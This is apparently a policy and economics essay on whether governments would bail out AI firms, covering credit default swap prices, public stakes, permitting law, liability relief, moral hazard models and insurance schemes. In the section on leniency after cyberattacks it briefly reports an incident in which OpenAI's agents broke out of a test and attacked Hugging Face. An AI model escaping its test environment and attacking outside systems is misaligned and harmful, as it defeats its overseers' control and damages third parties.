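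OpenAI may get a guarantee from a supplier instead. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported talks about Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, guaranteeing as much as $250 billion to help OpenAI lease computing capacity, according to Protos' *Credit default swaps forecast AI bankruptcies*. Over the same month, the yearly cost of insuring $10 million of Nvidia's own debt against default rose from about $40,000 to $82,000. The rise may also reflect Nvidia's other plans, since it was reportedly preparing AI commitments of more than $750 billion in all. Lenders can charge a private guarantor more interest when it takes on such commitments, but the federal government hardly faces that check.

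### Public stakes

In August 2025 the government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for just under 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, at $20.47 a share. The money came from grants that Congress had set aside for making chips in the United States, so Intel gave up shares for funds it had expected to receive largely as grants. The government took no seat on the board. Intel was losing money but was not about to default, and nobody claimed that its failure would bring down the banks. The argument for the deal was that the country needed a domestic manufacturer of advanced chips.

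In 2026, proposals for public stakes extended to AI developers and included a reported 5 percent stake in OpenAI. At the $840 billion valuation that advocates cited early in the year, that stake would be worth $42 billion, nearly five times what the government paid for its Intel shares. Its effect would depend on how the government acquired it. If OpenAI handed over existing shares, the public would gain from the company's success, but the company would receive no cash. If the government bought new shares, as it did with Intel, the purchase would add to the company's capital, which protects its lenders.

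The Intel deal contains no promise to Intel's lenders, but they might still read the government's stake as a sign of future help. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, worries that equity stakes imply a rescue "if things turn south" (Harikrishnan, 2025, *OpenAI's Spending Surge Rekindles Fears of an AI Bubble*). He thinks the government should have no money in the industry at all. Lenders made a similar inference about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose ties to the government convinced them that it guaranteed the firms' securities, even though the securities expressly disclaimed any guarantee.

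### Contracts, tax credits and electricity

Federal purchases from AI developers are small compared with the industry's spending. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The most OpenAI could receive is about one seven-thousandth of its $1.4 trillion of commitments, so the contract could matter as a sign of official favour but would cover very little of what OpenAI has committed to spend.

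The tax credit would be worth far more. It returns 35 percent of what a company invests in making chips, and Harikrishnan reports that OpenAI has lobbied to include data centres, servers and power equipment. If all the costs of a $10 billion data centre qualified, the Treasury would pay its owner $3.5 billion, whether or not the data centre ever made money. A guarantee pays only after a failure, so unlike a flat credit, it favours risky projects over safe ones. The credit would still encourage companies to build more.

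Support also reaches AI firms through their power suppliers. In November 2025 the Department of Energy agreed to lend $1 billion to help restart a Three Mile Island reactor whose output Microsoft has agreed to buy. A year later Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up permits for power plants, transmission lines and pipelines. The House approved it by 249 votes to 176 on December 1, 2026, and President Trump has pledged to sign it (Blum 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy*). Blum notes that the act is not mainly about AI, but that a shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to new data centres.

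Critics and supporters disagree about who will pay for the new power lines. Citing a Senate fact sheet, Edwards (2026) reports in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* that the act directs federal regulators to make large data centres cover their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who co-wrote the bill, cites an estimate that data centres would pay about $55 billion towards transmission over ten years, about $35 billion more than under current policy.

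Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, object that data centres would not have to pay in advance. Utilities would need only "reasonable financial assurances" that they could recover the cost from a data centre's owner or operator, which is often a shell company. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines for a data centre that agrees to repay $50 million a year for 20 years, ignoring interest. If the data centre closes after five years, $750 million remains unpaid. If its owner had posted $200 million in security, the utility's other customers or its shareholders would have to cover the remaining $550 million. The public's risk would therefore depend on which assurances regulators accept as reasonable.

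Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call the act a covert bailout. The law professor Cheryl Block used that term for help, such as looser rules or tax relief, that props up companies without openly paying them. Scherer also wrote *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a 2026 report for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate monopolies, so the two works are not independent assessments. The label seems too strong for the permitting rules, which also apply to solar farms and gas pipelines. Quicker permits make data centres cheaper to build, but they don't repay lenders if the developer runs out of money. The label fits the assurances better, since weak assurances would leave electricity customers covering some of a failed developer's costs.

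### Leniency after cyberattacks

Accounts differ over who the administration wants to shield from liability for cyberattacks. Trump's AI task force, a group of advisers, met on November 12, 2026. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, which relies on an administration statement, members discussed how critical infrastructure providers could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, described the resulting recommendation in a newsletter. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), agencies should give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith.

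On this description, the main beneficiaries would be companies that are attacked, such as hospitals or electricity suppliers. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes the measure the same way. But according to LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), the task force asked regulators to be lenient with AI companies whose own models carry out attacks. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer likewise say that the measure protects developers from having to pay damages. They are thinking of incidents like the one in summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

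The wording reported in the newsletter is broad enough to cover an AI developer that reports its own incident, so both readings may be partly right. Even then, the relief would be limited, because each agency could ignore the recommendation and victims could still sue if an agency declined to impose a fine. A shield against private lawsuits would generally need an act of Congress. If Congress passed one, victims would bear the losses, which would not appear in the federal budget.

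### Promises not to rescue

When Sacks ruled out a bailout in November 2025, he was referring to the failure of one company. Later that month, as the Open Markets Institute recounts, he wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth, that a reversal would risk a recession, and that "We can't afford to go backwards". The institute reads this as a hint that a bailout might come, though he may only have been arguing for light regulation. The two statements are compatible, because a government could let OpenAI fail but support the industry if investment collapsed everywhere.

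Some Democrats want Congress to refuse "any additional funds or exceptional regulatory support" to companies facing insolvency because of trouble in the AI market, and to help the people harmed instead. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* describes the proposal, a draft resolution by Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters that *The American Prospect* obtained in October 2026. The refusal would extend to financial institutions, so it would cover a bank that had lent too much to data centres as well as the data centres' owners.

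The draft is non-binding, and its sponsors had not introduced it when the report appeared. Casar wants a vote early in the next Congress, where Democrats will have a majority. A vote would put members on record, which would make a later rescue politically harder. It could not bind them, and even laws meant to limit rescues have left exceptions, as the 1991 bank law did for systemic risk. Lenders know that refusing help may be much harder for a government in a crisis than in a calm year.

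### What lenders charge

The price of credit default swaps should reflect how likely lenders think a rescue is. These contracts work like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults. Traders quote the premium in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so 100 basis points means $100,000 a year to insure $10 million of debt.

CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of AI chips, is the most expensive of the widely quoted AI borrowers to insure. *KI-Schulden* (2026), an article on a German investment site, gives prices for November 25, 2026, except Alphabet's, which is from November 20. The last column converts each price into a chance of default within five years, using the standard assumption that lenders lose 60 percent of their money in a default:

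chance of default in five years = 1 − exp(−5 × premium / 0.6).

| Borrower | Premium, basis points | Yearly cost of insuring $10 million | Implied chance of default in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 1,314 | $1,314,000 | 67% |
| SoftBank | 501 | $501,000 | 34% |
| Oracle | 356 | $356,000 | 26% |
| Alphabet | 93.7 | $93,700 | 8% |

Reuters' *Les écarts des swaps de défaut de crédit liés à l'IA s'élargissent* gives 68 percent for CoreWeave, so the simple formula comes close to the professional models. Daily Pakistan's *Tech Giants face AI Reality Check as Borrowing Costs, Credit Risks spike* puts an index of safer corporate borrowers at about 60 basis points in mid-October.

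CoreWeave's accounts explain much of the price. At the end of September it had $4 billion of equity and $87.4 billion of liabilities, Protos (2026) reported. Its equity was a little over 4 percent of its assets, about the same as for the example bank with capital of 4. In the third quarter it owed $846 million in net interest and earned $207 million from operations. It also depends on Microsoft, which provided about 67 percent of its revenue in 2025, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe* (2026). The bonds it sold in April at 9.75 percent interest had fallen to 74 cents on the dollar by November 25, which gives a new buyer a yield of almost 18 percent.

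If the government repaid CoreWeave's lenders on time, a swap on the company's debt would pay nothing, so the formula for large banks' borrowing costs, *q* × *L* × (1 − *p*), also applies to the swap's premium. With *L* at 0.6, the premium implies a chance of about 22 percent a year that CoreWeave becomes insolvent and is not rescued. If lenders put *p*, the chance of a rescue, at 50 percent, they would have to see an 89 percent chance of insolvency within five years. If they put it at 80 percent, they would have to see a two-in-three chance of insolvency within a single year. It is simpler to conclude that they expect little or no help.

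The figures are less precise than they look. KSL's *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?* notes that swaps on even large companies sometimes trade fewer than ten times a day, so a few deals can move the price. On October 15, different data services put CoreWeave's premium between about 1,040 and 1,190 basis points, according to ABC Money's *CoreWeave Credit Default Swaps Hit Record 1,038bp* (2026). The premium also overstates how likely sellers think default is, because they charge for bearing risk as well as for expected losses. Traders on the betting site Polymarket gave CoreWeave a 28 percent chance of bankruptcy by 2029, according to Protos. If the true chance of insolvency is that low, the premium is even harder to reconcile with investors expecting a rescue, unless most of it is payment for risk.

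Alphabet, Google's parent, is very profitable and unlikely to become insolvent, so its premium would be low whether or not lenders expected the government to rescue it. A borrower's premium is strong evidence about whether lenders expect a rescue only if the borrower is in danger of insolvency. CoreWeave's premium is informative for this reason, but only about CoreWeave. Another company could buy its buildings and chips out of bankruptcy and keep them running for Microsoft, so officials could let CoreWeave's lenders lose money without losing the computing capacity.

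None of the prices in the table is for OpenAI or Anthropic, which have raised most of their money by selling shares. Some indirect evidence comes from OpenAI's partners Oracle, which is building data centres for it, and SoftBank, one of its largest investors. According to Mint's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes*, insuring Oracle's debt cost at most 111 basis points in mid-November 2025, so the price had more than tripled a year later. Lenders would probably have worried less about Oracle if they had been sure that the government would keep OpenAI paying its bills. But Oracle has also borrowed heavily itself, and that alone could explain the higher premium.

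### Are AI firms too important to fail?

Furman says they are not, because "they're not banks". The recession that followed the collapse of technology shares in 2000 was shallow, and he expects something similar if AI shares fall. The housing crash did more damage because banks, money market funds and insurers all held mortgage securities that they believed to be safe. He also thinks that technology shares are a smaller part of household wealth than housing was. Furman advises OpenAI part-time on labour issues, though his answer gives its lenders no reason to expect a rescue. The Open Markets Institute, which is far more hostile to the industry, agrees that its collapse would not spread as a banking collapse does.

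The investor Paul Kedrosky and Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser, told Axios that the damage from OpenAI's failure could be much wider. Singh argues that if OpenAI faltered, Microsoft and Meta would feel less pressure to keep buying chips, and the price of chips would drop. Because chips serve as collateral for billions of dollars of loans, the collateral behind lenders' other loans would lose value too. Falling bond prices damaged many free banks at once in much the same way. Singh nevertheless doubts that the government would step in, so he does not call OpenAI too big to fail.

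Two changes have weakened Furman's comparison since he made it in December 2025. Lenders now carry more of the risk. By July 2026 Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave together had about $460 billion of direct debt and another $1.2 trillion of lease commitments, according to Protos. The stock market is also larger relative to the economy. The Open Markets Institute puts the value of American stock markets at over 210 percent of GDP in March 2026, compared with 150 percent at the peak of the dot-com boom. AI companies are still not banks, but both changes suggest that a crash would hurt more than the one in 2000.

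Furman's argument about runs is stronger. CoreWeave's bondholders cannot ask for their money before the bonds fall due, so they cannot run on the company as depositors run on a bank. A company that spends more than it earns can still fail when investors stop supplying new money. In the first nine months of 2026 CoreWeave spent $23.6 billion on buildings and equipment and took in $5.6 billion from its operations, so it had to find $18 billion elsewhere. Because that kind of failure takes months, officials have time to arrange an orderly bankruptcy, unlike regulators facing a bank run over a weekend.

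However, the government could rescue an AI firm for reasons other than financial contagion. Friar justified the backstop partly by the need to stay ahead of China, and the government bought its Intel shares for similar strategic reasons. This argument is much stronger for a company that develops advanced models for the Defense Department than for one that rents out buildings. Sacks's point about five competitors is also a weaker answer to it if several of them run short of money at the same time, which could happen because they rely on many of the same investors and chip suppliers.

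## What an expected rescue could do to risk-taking by AI firms

An AI firm can lose its lenders' money by building data centres that never earn back their cost. It can also harm people who have no dealings with it, for example if its software shuts down a power grid. A bank's bad loans, by contrast, mainly hurt the bank and whoever funded or insured it. A government might promise to cover an AI firm's debts, the damage it does to outsiders, or both, and each promise would change different decisions.

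### Building too much with borrowed money

Suppose a data centre costs 100. It will be worth 150 if demand for AI is strong and 40 if demand is weak, and the two are equally likely. Its average value is 95, so nobody should build it. The owners would put in 20 and borrow 80. The table shows how the owners' prospects change when lenders think the government might repay them in full if the owners cannot.

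| Chance of rescue | Lenders ask for | Owners expect back on their 20 | Government expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 15 | 0 |
| 1/7 | 110 | 20 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 93.3 | 28.3 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 80 | 35 | 20 |

With no prospect of a rescue, the owners would turn 20 into 15 on average, so they don't build. Building pays once lenders put the chance of a rescue above one in seven, compared with one in three for the example bank. When a project is only slightly wasteful, a fairly small expected chance of rescue can be enough to get it built.

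The result depends on how much the owners borrow. If they put in 50 of their own money, the project would be unattractive even if the lenders were certain to be rescued. This limits the effect on OpenAI and Anthropic, which rely mainly on shareholders. Companies that supply computing power, such as CoreWeave and Oracle, borrow far more. But an AI lab's long lease works much like a debt, so a government that kept OpenAI paying its rent would also protect its landlords' lenders. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt suggests that its lenders expect little help, so the effect on building is probably small now.

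The waste may also be smaller than the example implies. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, argues that much of the money in the AI boom is committed to data centres and chips that do not exist yet, and that other users could take over existing data centres. If the data centre in the example were worth 60 instead of 40 when demand was weak, its average value would be 105 and it would be worth building without any help. This argument applies better to buildings and power connections than to chips, which newer chips soon outperform.

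Leicht gives three reasons to doubt that a financial rescue would come. First, there is less need to save assets that others can reuse than to save a car factory. Second, governments rescued carmakers in 2008–09 because they employed many voters in an important state, and Lockheed in 1971 because the armed forces needed it. But OpenAI employs few people, and a collapse in AI revenue would itself cast doubt on the industry's strategic value. Third, AI is unpopular, so voters might punish a president who bailed it out.

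### How limited assets weaken the incentive to take care

Suppose a firm is worth 100 to its owners, including expected future profits. It has a 1 percent chance of causing 1,000 of harm to outsiders, for which a court would hold it liable. Spending 4 on safety would halve that chance.

The spending cuts the expected harm from 10 to 5, so society gains 5 for a cost of 4. But the owners can lose no more than the 100 their firm is worth, so the spending cuts their own expected loss only from 1 to 0.5. They would gain 0.5 by spending 4, so they choose not to spend it. Such a firm is judgment-proof, meaning it owns too little to pay for the harm it might cause.

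| If the harm occurs | Firm pays | Victims bear | Taxpayers pay | Owners' gain from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm could pay everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Limited assets, no rescue | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Government pays victims what the firm cannot | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0.5 |
| Government pays victims in full and spares the owners | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

Limited assets remove 4.5 of the 5 in incentive to halve the risk, and a certain rescue of the owners removes the last 0.5. The rescue doesn't change the decision about spending 4, because the owners would have refused anyway. It does matter for cheaper precautions, since if halving the risk cost only 0.3, the owners would do it without a rescue and skip it with one. A rescue also matters more for smaller accidents. If the harm were 100, the firm could pay for all of it and would have the right incentive unless it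 was promised a rescue.

A rescue that compensates victims but lets the owners lose their firm costs taxpayers a great deal without making the owners any more careless.

Spending 4 on care would benefit the firm only if it were worth more than 800. The real cost to the firm is slightly less than 4, because if it goes bankrupt, its victims might otherwise have collected the money it spent on care. In this example the difference is only 0.02, and it is always small when accidents are rare.

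### Which AI firms could pay?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked how many AI developers are judgment-proof. He tested them against a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it easily. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic lacked the cash in 2025 but might have raised it, provided the accident had not frightened investors away.

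Trout concluded that limited assets were not the main reason to expect the AI industry to take too little care, reversing the emphasis of his earlier work. His intuition was that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if the law made them hold $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash.

The conclusion depends heavily on the $20 billion, which is how much insurers can cover, not how much damage AI could do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a worst case in which about $100 billion of direct damage sets off a slowdown that costs several trillion dollars of GDP. Few firms could pay for the direct damage, and none could cover the lost GDP. OpenAI's valuation has risen a lot since Trout's article, but investors would pay much less for its shares after it had caused a disaster.

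Ordinary insurance fills little of the gap. Trout expects existing policies to exclude losses from war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and notes that insurers have begun to exclude AI risks more generally.

### Charity hazard and public anger

Governments find it hard to refuse help after a disaster, and people who expect that help have less reason to buy insurance or take care. Economists call this charity hazard. According to Trout, it applies to AI firms only if a possible disaster is large enough to force an emergency response and officials consider the industry so important to the economy or national security that they would prop it up afterwards.

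He thinks the first condition holds until researchers can rule out more of the dangers that experts describe, such as criminals using AI to make biological weapons. He thinks the second is increasingly likely to hold, because administrations of both parties have treated AI as vital. Leicht's doubts about the industry's strategic value apply less to an accident than to a collapse in revenue, because a model that disabled a power grid would clearly be powerful.

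Charity can take forms other than a bailout. The government might contain the damage at its own expense, support the victims, or give the firm cheap loans and contracts to help it recover sooner. Trout's cursory look at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill suggested that such help was quite limited, though the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services and funds. If officials later recover these costs from the firm, its owners still have a reason to be careful.

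Public anger works in the other direction. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American regulators tightened their rules and the industry's expansion slowed. Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Trout argues that the more likely an AI accident is to provoke this kind of backlash, the less likely a bailout becomes. If *r* is the chance that the government spares the owners, their gain from halving the risk in the example is

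0.5 × (1 − *r*),

which is 0.1 when they think a rescue 80 percent likely and 0.4 when they think it 20 percent likely. An expected backlash against the firm therefore restores some of the incentive that the rescue removed, but not the much larger part that limited assets removed.

Trout says only that rescue and backlash are partly mutually exclusive. That caution fits what happened to large banks, since the Treasury put capital into them in October 2008 and Congress tightened their rules in 2010. Owners of an AI firm might likewise expect to keep it through a rescue and face stricter rules later.

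Those rules would also apply to their competitors. Suppose an accident at one laboratory would cost each of five laboratories $50 million in lost business. The industry would lose $250 million, but each laboratory counts only its own $50 million when it decides how careful to be. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators described themselves as "hostages of each other" and set up a joint body to inspect one another's plants.

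*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) points out that delay after an AI accident may do less damage than delay in a pandemic or a financial crisis, which weakens the case for unconditional public cover. Officials would have to stop an attack on a power grid at once, but they could take months to decide who should compensate the victims.

### Large future profits can encourage caution or a race

A bank's owners become more cautious when their charter is valuable, because they lose it if the bank fails. The owners of a leading AI laboratory also have much to lose, because they expect large profits. But a bank with a protected charter keeps its profits by staying open, whereas an AI laboratory may have to beat its rivals before it earns the profits its owners expect.

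Suppose two laboratories compete for a prize of 2,000 and each has an even chance of winning. Each is then worth 1,000, enough to pay for the harm in the earlier example. Spending 4 on safety saves a laboratory 5, but if the safety work also delays a release and lowers the chance of winning by 1 percentage point, it costs another 20. The laboratory then skips the safety work, even though it is not judgment-proof. Doubling the prize makes the problem worse, because the delay then costs 40 while the safety work still saves only 5.

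Trout thinks competition of this kind is one of the strongest pressures on AI developers. He distinguishes accidents that hurt customers from those that hurt outsiders. Competition encourages a laboratory to stop its chatbot from inventing facts, because that wins customers, but preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers. As evidence, he cites reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's closure of its team on controlling future systems, and a survey in which about 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and researchers might want more safety research for many reasons. It is consistent with competition making developers less careful, but it does not measure how much less.

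A shortage of money adds to the pressure to take risks. Trout draws on a 2017 model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm can fail either because it earns too little or because it causes an accident. If low earnings are the greater danger, the firm spends even less on care than its limited assets alone would lead it to spend, but it may spend more than is efficient if an accident is the greater danger.

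So a promise to cover financial losses could sometimes make a firm safer. Suppose the firm worth 100 could halve its accident risk at a cost of 0.3, but doing so would also raise its chance of running out of money by 1 percentage point. The owners would gain 0.5 and lose 1.3, so they would not do it. If they expected the government to save them from running out of money, but not from the consequences of an accident, the loss would fall to 0.3 and they would go ahead. If they expected to be saved in both cases, they would gain nothing from halving the accident risk and would again choose not to. The government would have to convince owners that it would help after one kind of failure and refuse after the other. That distinction would be hard to keep if an accident frightened investors and the firm ran out of money as a result.

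### Could a favoured firm draw capital from careful rivals?

When some states insured their banks, deposits moved from national banks in those states to the insured banks. An AI firm that investors expect the government to save might gain an advantage over its rivals in a similar way. Leicht thinks this advantage matters more to OpenAI than an actual bailout, because a firm that has taken one would struggle to regain investors' trust. The impression that OpenAI is too big to fail helps it win funding, data centre deals and favourable policy before any bailout.

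Suppose two laboratories each borrow 100 for a year, and each has a one-in-ten chance of failing, in which case lenders recover nothing. Lenders would want 111.1 back from a laboratory without government support, but only 105.3 from one they thought had an even chance of being rescued if it failed. The favoured laboratory saves 5.8 a year, more than the 4 that safety costs in the earlier example. It can spend the savings on chips and staff, and a rival that also pays for safety falls further behind.

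Whether this makes the industry more dangerous depends on why the government favours a firm. The sources of protection that Leicht lists are a link to the stock market, many deals with powerful partners, and importance as a utility. A firm gains all three by growing, and none requires it to be careful. If officials instead supported whichever laboratory had the best safety record, capital would flow to careful firms.

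Unprotected rivals may also take more risk, as the competitors of protected banks did. A laboratory that expects to fall behind a protected leader has less future profit to lose, so it has more reason to gamble on an early release.

The comparison with deposits is imperfect because insured depositors were promised repayment, while shareholders in an AI laboratory might lose everything in a rescue that saved its lenders and suppliers. Shareholders would benefit from an expected rescue only indirectly, through cheaper debt and better terms. Nobody has measured whether capital has moved between AI firms because of such expectations. Sarah Friar's remark about a federal backstop probably reduced any advantage firms gained from them because, as Leicht notes, it drew a public refusal from the White House and alerted critics.

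A guarantee open to every AI laboratory would not favour one over another, though it would draw capital into AI from other industries. Leicht supports this kind of help and objects mainly to help for a single company.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Insolvent thrifts grew by offering higher interest on insured deposits, which AI laboratories cannot do. A laboratory in trouble has to raise money from investors who could lose their whole stake. They may still invest because the possible gains are very large, but they have a reason to assess the risk first.

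An expected rescue is more worrying for AI firms than for banks because AI firms are less supervised. Bank examiners can inspect a bank's loans, restrict its growth and close it, but no federal agency has comparable powers over an AI laboratory. When examinations fell in the Dallas district in 1983, insured thrifts there took more risk than thrifts elsewhere. An AI firm with an implicit guarantee would start with even less oversight than the Dallas thrifts had.

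The possible losses also differ in scale. A deposit insurer can lose no more than the bank owes its depositors. In the basic example, capital of 12 against assets of 100 was enough to stop the owners from gambling. The harm an AI firm might do does not depend on the size of its balance sheet, and the firm in the harm example would need to be worth eight times as much before it took the right precaution. Bank-style rules could therefore do much to prevent overbuilding, but by themselves they could do little to prevent harm to outsiders.

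A single accident could cause both kinds of loss. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80 percent of the AI models businesses deploy, so a fault in one could harm many customers at once. If investors then withdrew from the whole industry, companies that had borrowed to build data centres would fail while victims were asking for help, and the government would be choosing which losses to cover in the middle of a crisis.

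### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance makes a firm pay for possible harm before it happens. If the firm worth 100 had to insure against the full loss of 1,000, a fair premium would be 10 without the safety work and 5 with it. Spending 4 on the safety work would then save 5 in premiums. The law has to compel insurance because a judgment-proof firm has no reason to insure against losses it would never pay.

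The premium must fall when the firm takes care. If the insurer charged 10 regardless, the owners would gain nothing from the safety work, compared with 0.5 without insurance. Flat premiums for deposit insurance had the same defect. The cover must also be large enough. If insurance paid the first 500 of losses and the firm's own 100 went next, the owners would gain only 3 from halving the risk, too little to justify spending 4.

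Trout compares a broad insurance mandate with a narrow one. Under a broad mandate, many AI companies would buy modest policies. He expects insurers to exclude catastrophes from these, wait for claims data and do little to reduce risk. The largest companies would insure themselves with their own money through captives, which are insurers they own.

He prefers a mandate that covers only the few most advanced developers and only specified catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a highly rated insurer. It could not use an insurer it owns, and the policy could not exclude biological attacks or infrastructure failures. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at 6 to 10 percent of the limit per year, but that cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. At 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million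 a year. The fair price in the harm example was 1 percent of the limit, so the higher quotes partly reflect how little insurers know.

To fill the gap, Trout proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threatening to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly if the developers do not. A mutual could pay for safety research that no single developer would fund because its competitors would benefit too. His main precedent is the nuclear industry, whose mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires plant owners to join the inspection body founded after Three Mile Island and uses the inspections when it sets premiums.

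Insurers have a mixed record as regulators. Trout cites studies in which compulsory or risk-priced insurance reduced oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, while cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made firms less careful. Cyber insurers have at times hired lawyers who helped clients hide damaging information instead of fixing the problem. Nuclear operators already had liability insurance at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. A mutual of AI developers could also keep out competitors, as the New York Clearing House kept out trust companies. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI, although the company did not fund his article.

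### A public insurer that charges for risk

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed a compulsory government programme to cover harms too large for any private insurer. Trout argued that governments cannot credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster, so they already carry the risk and might as well charge for it. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a certain amount of computing power. A government agency would estimate the cost of each kind of disaster, and experts, including the developers, would estimate its likelihood in a survey.

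The developers would have a motive to play down the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee and using a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Under this rule, each expert gives an estimate and also predicts what the others will answer. Answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted earn a bonus. If experts believe that most of the others are honest, they earn the most by being honest too.

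Experts can be honest and still be wrong. In the harm example, the fee falls by more than 4 only if they put the risk above 0.8 percent. If they mistakenly put it at 0.1 percent, the fee would fall only from 1 to 0.5, and the developer would not spend the money. Deposit insurers can check their estimates against many past bank failures, but there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from.

The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula. If developers give a project *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, its total funding is

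(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)².

A project that receives 100 from one developer gets no public money. If four developers give 25 each, the total is (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)² = 400, so the government adds 300. The formula favours research that many developers find useful, but it also rewards developers who secretly agree to fund one another's projects, so the government would have to police such agreements.

Existing public schemes show how hard it is to price risk. The government's old nuclear indemnity charged each plant according to its maximum power output, so an operator could not lower the fee by running the plant more safely. The terrorism insurance programme created after the attacks of September 11, 2001 collects its charges after an attack, at essentially flat rates. Private insurers still offered more cover under both schemes, because they knew their own losses were capped. Congress later replaced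 the nuclear indemnity with a larger contribution from the industry. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which private insurers would pay first, the developers together second, and the government last. For nuclear plants, the first layer is $500 million and the second is about $15 billion.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* objects that state-backed compensation could let firms keep the profits while the public bears the losses, and could lead countries to compete by weakening their rules. The objection is strongest against free or flat-rate cover. A fee that accurately reflected risk would answer much of it. But Congress stopped charging most banks for deposit insurance in 1996, as soon as the fund looked healthy, and AI developers would have the same reason to lobby for lower fees in quiet years.

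### Licences, capital rules and rescues that spare only customers

A licence could require the precaution directly. In the race example, a rule that applied to both laboratories would delay both, so neither would lose its place. Spending 4 to save 5 would then be worthwhile again. The regulator would need to know which precautions work, and could not stop a foreign competitor from skipping them.

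Limiting the number of licences would also lower the chance that at least one laboratory wrongly judges a dangerous system to be safe. If each laboratory independently had a one-in-ten chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one made it would be 41 percent with five laboratories and 27 percent with three. But with fewer laboratories, the government would find it harder to let any one of them fail. The limits on new banks after 1935 may have made banks safer but also protected existing banks from competition.

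Capital rules work better against financial risk than against harm to outsiders. In the first example, requiring the owners to supply half the cost of the data centre would have removed the temptation, even with a certain rescue. To deter harm to outsiders, the rules would have to make the firm worth 100 raise another 700. Evans and Gilpatric nonetheless prefer a minimum level of assets to compulsory insurance for firms short of money. Trout replies that if a firm must close when its assets fall below a minimum, raising the minimum puts more firms close to closure and makes them more desperate.

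The government could also decide in advance to keep an AI firm's services running for customers while its owners lose everything and its lenders take losses. Regulators did something similar in 2023, when they protected Silicon Valley Bank's depositors but not its shareholders. In the data centre example, lenders who believed this would ask for 120 and the owners would not build. In the harm example, the policy would preserve the owners' 0.5 but add nothing to it, so it would have to be combined with insurance or a licence.

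An AI firm would also be harder to rescue than a bank. A bank's loans keep their terms when the FDIC takes over, but much of an AI firm's value lies in the skills of its staff, who can leave. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors, and in 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave when the board tried to remove Sam Altman. Officials who wanted the models to keep working might have to offer the firm's existing managers and researchers a share in the rescued company, and those people would then have less to fear from its failure.
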